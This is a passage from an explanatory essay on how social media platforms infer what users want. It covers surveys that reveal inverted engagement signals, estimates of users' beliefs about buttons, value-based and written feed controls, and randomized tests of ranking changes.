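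Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that can't come from observation alone "normative assumptions", because they include judgements about what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For example, most people would conclude that a man who pulls at a door marked "push" wants to get in, not that he enjoys pulling doors.

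An observer can also look for evidence beyond the behaviour itself. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of people's behaviour on tasks where their rewards are already known. If the woman with the recipe app says that she wants more soup recipes and then presses the arrow, an observer can use that information to reinterpret her presses on pasta recipes.

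## Methods that detect or prevent inversions

A platform that doesn't know whether replies mean interest can ask some of the people who replied. Their answers provide evidence beyond the behaviour itself, which the platform can use to reinterpret everyone else's replies.

### Checking signals against surveys

The platform picks a random sample of posts and asks the people who saw them whether they want more like these. It adds posts that people have acted on, because some actions are rare in a random sample. Then it calculates the share of posts that people wanted more of, both overall and among the posts they replied to. If the share is lower among the posts they replied to, a reply is evidence that the person doesn't want more posts like that one.

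In this invented example, people want 60% of the posts they see. The ratio is the odds that they want a post given that they took the action, divided by the odds for all posts. Its logarithm can serve as the action's weight.

| Action | Posts people wanted | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 90% | 6.0 | +1.79 |
| Reply to a friend | 75% | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| Reply to a stranger | 45% | 0.55 | −0.61 |

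If the platform was counting replies to strangers in a post's favour, the survey has found an inversion. Pooling all replies would have hidden it. If half of all replies go to friends, people wanted 60% of the posts they replied to, the same as for posts overall, so replies seem to carry no information about what people want.

Milli and colleagues relied on the "See less often" button instead of surveys in their Twitter model. They assumed that once someone presses it, the actions that led to the press no longer affect the chance that she values the tweet. A Facebook superhider who liked a baby photo and then hid it would violate that assumption, and a survey could reveal this.

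Surveys of this kind are now common. At a workshop summarised in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), staff from five of the seven large platforms represented said they already used surveys about individual items. Most items never get a response, so platforms train a model to predict how people would have answered.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well a video matched their interests. Facebook used the answers to check its old rules for inferring interest and to train a model to replace them.

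| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos labelled as interesting that really were | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Interesting videos it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The old rules were weak, but on average they did not invert people's interests, even though less than half of the videos they labelled as interesting really were. The three figures together imply that only about 39% of all the videos matched people's interests, so the old rules labelled 45% of the interesting videos and about 31% of the others as interesting. The new model labels 66% and 25%, respectively.

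In a test with more than 10 million users, the new model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut the number of low ratings by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are a limited check on the model because Meta had trained it on answers to the same kind of question.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The question appeared after both watched and skipped videos. The ranking added a fixed bonus to a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, and subtracted a growing penalty if it was below 38%. Videos in between kept their scores.

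Over 14 days, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. The drop in complaints is encouraging, but the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, which gave it some direct help in avoiding complaints. The question also may not measure what users want, since someone who expects to spend tomorrow evening on videos she regrets could truthfully answer "very likely".

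### Who answers, and how often

Few people answer these surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that people respond to fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so a person who watches 200 videos a day would answer less than once every 50 days. Surveys can therefore show what an action means for a large group but not for each user, which is why Facebook's correction for superhiders had to rely on their behaviour.

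Kuaishou trained a separate part of the model on these rare answers so that billions of clicks wouldn't outweigh them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%.

Li and colleagues also checked the questionnaire by confirming that satisfied viewers were more active than usual on the same videos and dissatisfied viewers less active. This shows that people weren't answering at random, but it would be a poor test of a survey meant to find inversions, because in an inversion the answers should not match the behaviour. The question also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who leave immediately are never asked.

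Users who answer a platform's questions may differ from those who don't. TikTok corrects for this by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the user's estimated chance of answering. For example, if 1,000 keen users answer 10% of the time and 9,000 reluctant users answer 1% of the time, the platform gets 100 answers from the first group and 90 from the second. If 80% of the keen users and 50% of the reluctant ones liked a video, the true share who liked it is 53%, but a plain average of the answers gives 66%. Weighting the answers by 10 and 100 gives 53%.

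Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, report that after TikTok launched a ranking model trained on its surveys, dislikes fell by 2.57% and reports by 1.75%. The model learned from survey answers and not from the dislike button, so the fall in dislikes is a fairly independent check. But if reluctant users answer only when a video annoys them, the weights can't correct for it, because those few answers misrepresent what these users think of other videos. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people tap an answer at random.

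### Estimating what the user believes

Surveys reveal what people want, but a platform may also need to know what they think its buttons do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) introduces a method that estimates a person's beliefs about what their actions do from tasks where their goal is already known, then uses those beliefs to infer what they want in other tasks.

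For example, the recipe app asks the woman who has its two icons mixed up to get rid of soup recipes. Three times, she presses the plus, which brings more of them. With the strength of preference assumed earlier, someone who understood the icons would press the plus 12% of the time, compared with 88% for someone who had them reversed. If the app starts from even odds, her three presses raise the odds that she has them reversed to about 400 to 1. When she later presses the other icon, the arrow, on a pasta recipe, the app can infer that she wants more pasta.

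Reddy and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. They use the exponential rule for P(*a* | *s*), the probability that a person in situation *s* chooses action *a*, but replace the immediate reward with Q. This is everything she expects to gain from now on if she takes the action:

Q(*s*, *a*) = average over T of [R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)]

T is her beliefs about which situation *s′* will follow, R is the reward for the task, and γ is how much she values the future. V(*s′*) = log Σ exp(Q(*s′*, *b*)) is how good the next situation looks to her. This method uses tasks where R is known and solves for T, whereas most methods set T to what really happens and solve for R.

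To do so, the algorithm searches for the T and Q that minimise

−Σ log P(*a* | *s*) + (ρ/2) Σ δ²

The first sum is small when the model predicts the person's actions well. In the second sum, δ is the gap between the two sides of the equation for Q, so the penalty keeps Q consistent with the beliefs attributed to her. The constant ρ sets the weight of this penalty.

A single known task isn't enough. If the app only asks the woman to get rid of soup recipes, her presses could also be explained by a belief that every icon removes soup. Tasks with different goals rule out that explanation. The researchers also tried allowing only beliefs in which each action leads to a result that some action could really produce.

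In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that "left" might mean "down". A standard method that assumed she understood the controls failed to learn her goals, but it learned them accurately once it used an algorithm's estimate of what she believed the controls did. Estimating her beliefs and goals together worked much less well, as Armstrong and Mindermann's results would suggest.

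Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. There were nine possible landing sites, which gave nine tasks with known goals. People played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. In the assisted version, the computer worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then fired whichever engines would really take it there. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order.

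With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier for anyone to land. The study is therefore good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the algorithm had correctly inferred what players believed.

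A feed would need several things that the game supplied:

- **Known goals.** The platform could ask new users to remove a topic from a practice feed, or watch what people do after saying in a survey that they want less of it.
- **A short list of possible beliefs.** The learned models of the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers. For a feed, the list might include "hiding a post archives it" and "a like is visible only to my friend".
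- **Stable beliefs and a known system.** The method assumes that the person's beliefs don't change and that the designers know what each action really does. X changes its weights often enough to strain both assumptions.
- **Actions aimed at the feed.** The nurse who corrects vaccine claims isn't trying to change her recommendations. A model of her would have to include her wish to inform other readers.

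The practice tasks would take up users' time, and the people who most need them might skip them. For a single confusing button, a clearer label takes less effort.

### Ranking by stated values

A feed can also ignore the user's reactions and rank posts by what she says matters to her. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built in 2025 on Schwartz's 19 values. Some of the same researchers used these values in the study of values on X.

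GPT-4o rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. X similarly scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions.

If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post about neighbours cooking for a sick friend, rated 6 for caring, might score 6 × 1 = 6. A post about a promotion, rated 5 for achievement and 1 for caring, would score 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. GPT-4o's ratings are reasonably reliable, since they came slightly closer to the average human rating than individual human raters' did.

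The first experiment tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In March 2025, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They had to say which contained more of that value, and were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognition ranged from 47.1% for feeds ranked by not upsetting other people to 100% for feeds ranked by power over others, which only four people judged.

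In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, then tried to pick out the feed they had designed. Those who changed one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the order of the new feed was almost uncorrelated with X's (a rank correlation of 0.06).

These experiments show that people can see the controls' effects, but not that they preferred the new feeds, because the researchers asked people which feed matched the values, not which one they wanted. Each test lasted a single session. The system could only reorder posts that X had already chosen for the user, so any inversion in X's choice of posts would remain.

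People may also want to read things that don't match their values. The slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the same people's questionnaire answers. A woman who values public safety may set the slider for it low because she is tired of reading about crime.

Such a feed might also show users only content they agree with. Someone who turns tradition down to −1 may rarely see a good argument for it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can move a value from its usual level in the population, or adding posts that express opposing values but appeal to many kinds of people. Both ideas would add variety by following the user's stated preferences less closely, and the experiments tested neither.

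### Letting users write what they want

A written request such as "less football" leaves little doubt about whether the user wants more or less of something. In September 2025, Musk promised that "by November or certainly December" X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, according to Tubefilter's *What would happen if you could talk directly to the recommendation algorithm?* (2025). Tubefilter also relayed a report, which Meta hadn't confirmed, that Meta's rival to X, Threads, was experimenting with a tool that would let people change their feed by tagging an account called @threads.algo in a post. The written interests that *CLEAR* describes for Instagram are similar.

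Bluesky, another social network, lets outsiders build feeds, and people have published tens of thousands. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it for an independent test of written controls with 400 people in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. Everyone first described the feed they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned each person either to an interview with a language model or to rewriting the description alone with similar instructions. A language model used the descriptions to select and rank real Bluesky posts.

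The interviewer asked what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what would make a post useful or annoying. It also raised questions people hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light humour.

| Compared with the feed from their first description | Share of people interviewed |
|---|---|
| Preferred the feed from the interview | 48% |
| No preference | 23% |
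| Preferred the first feed | 29% |

People who rewrote their descriptions without an interviewer were split almost evenly between their old and new feeds, so the benefit came mostly from the interviewer's questions rather than the instructions. Popowski and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong. For example, people who ask for "funny posts" discover what they left out only when the feed fills with jokes they dislike.

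The comparison included only written feeds, so it doesn't show that people would choose any of them over a feed that learns from their behaviour. Even after the interview, 29% preferred the first version.

Written controls also help only those who use them. At most platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, no more than a few percent of people used ranking controls other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find. Writing a sentence takes more effort than pressing a switch, so even fewer people may use written controls. Written requests can also become outdated. For example, a request for less football made during a tournament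 may still be in effect after the tournament ends.

### Showing people less and measuring the result

The most direct way to test whether a signal means users want something or object to it is to act on one interpretation for a random group of users. For example, a company could show the group less of a kind of post they often reply to. This should leave them worse off if they reply because they want those posts, and better off if they reply because they object to them. The company has to measure the effect by something other than replies, which will fall either way.

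In this example with invented numbers, a platform takes 100,000 people who often reply to strangers' political posts and shows half of them fewer such posts for a month. It then asks everyone whether they were satisfied with what they saw that week, and 10% of each group answers.

| Users | Answers per group | Satisfied, usual feed | Satisfied, fewer such posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 60.1% | 64.1% |
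| Reply once and leave | 3,500 | 58% | 68% |
| Keep the argument going | 1,500 | 65% | 55% |

Overall satisfaction rises by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 2. On average, then, a reply was a sign that people wanted less, the opposite of what the platform had assumed. But the old interpretation was right for the 30% who keep arguing, so reversing the weight for everyone would fix the inversion for the others and create one for them. The platform should also decide how to divide people before it sees the results, since at least one way of dividing them will usually show a large difference by chance.

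Facebook has not published such a test of replies, but an internal analysis from 2022 describes a similar test of another signal, presses of the small X in the corner of a post. The company used these presses to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked those posts lower. Survey answers that posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, which supports treating the X as a sign of dislike, at least on average.

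A company that stops a test too early can draw the wrong conclusion. When YouTube lowered the rank of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Even over two years, though, activity only measures how much people use a service, and they can keep using one that makes them unhappy.

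Broad measures of satisfaction are hard to improve. Facebook's large 2018 change in favour of conversations raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. In the example above, shrinking the margin of error to half a point would take about 74,000 answers per group, more than small companies can collect. Narrow questions work better. Staff at one platform said they could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it very hard to raise general well-being.

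These tests also have a cost for users, because one group spends weeks with the worse feed.

### The limits of asking, and the case for behaviour

People's answers depend on how a survey is worded. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

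A company can also choose the question that gives the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but it makes the answers weaker evidence of what users wanted.

People may also describe who they would like to be, as Netflix subscribers did when they gave documentaries five stars. Making them choose between options can help. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) has young adults allocate coins across types of news source and compares their allocations with what they engage with. Because the coins are limited, participants will find it harder to claim to want more of everything, but they can still give every coin to serious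 newspapers without consequence.

What users want also changes over time. Kuaishou's question measures how a user feels about the current video, which may differ from how she feels about the hour she spent watching. An answer she gave in January may be wrong by March, while her behaviour keeps providing new evidence.

Ranking by behaviour also produces feeds that people use more. In 2020 experiments, Facebook users who got a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on the site over three months, and Instagram users spent 10% less. In a long-running Twitter comparison, people with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Greater use is weak evidence of what people want on reflection, but many users would probably miss the posts that the ranking finds.

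Surveys need to be combined with behavioural data. One platform used a model to predict survey answers, and its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Without a record of what people do, the model would have little information to use. Facebook's survey model for Reels takes the main ranking system's predictions about each user as inputs, so it still relies on likes, shares and viewing time for the many videos that nobody has rated.
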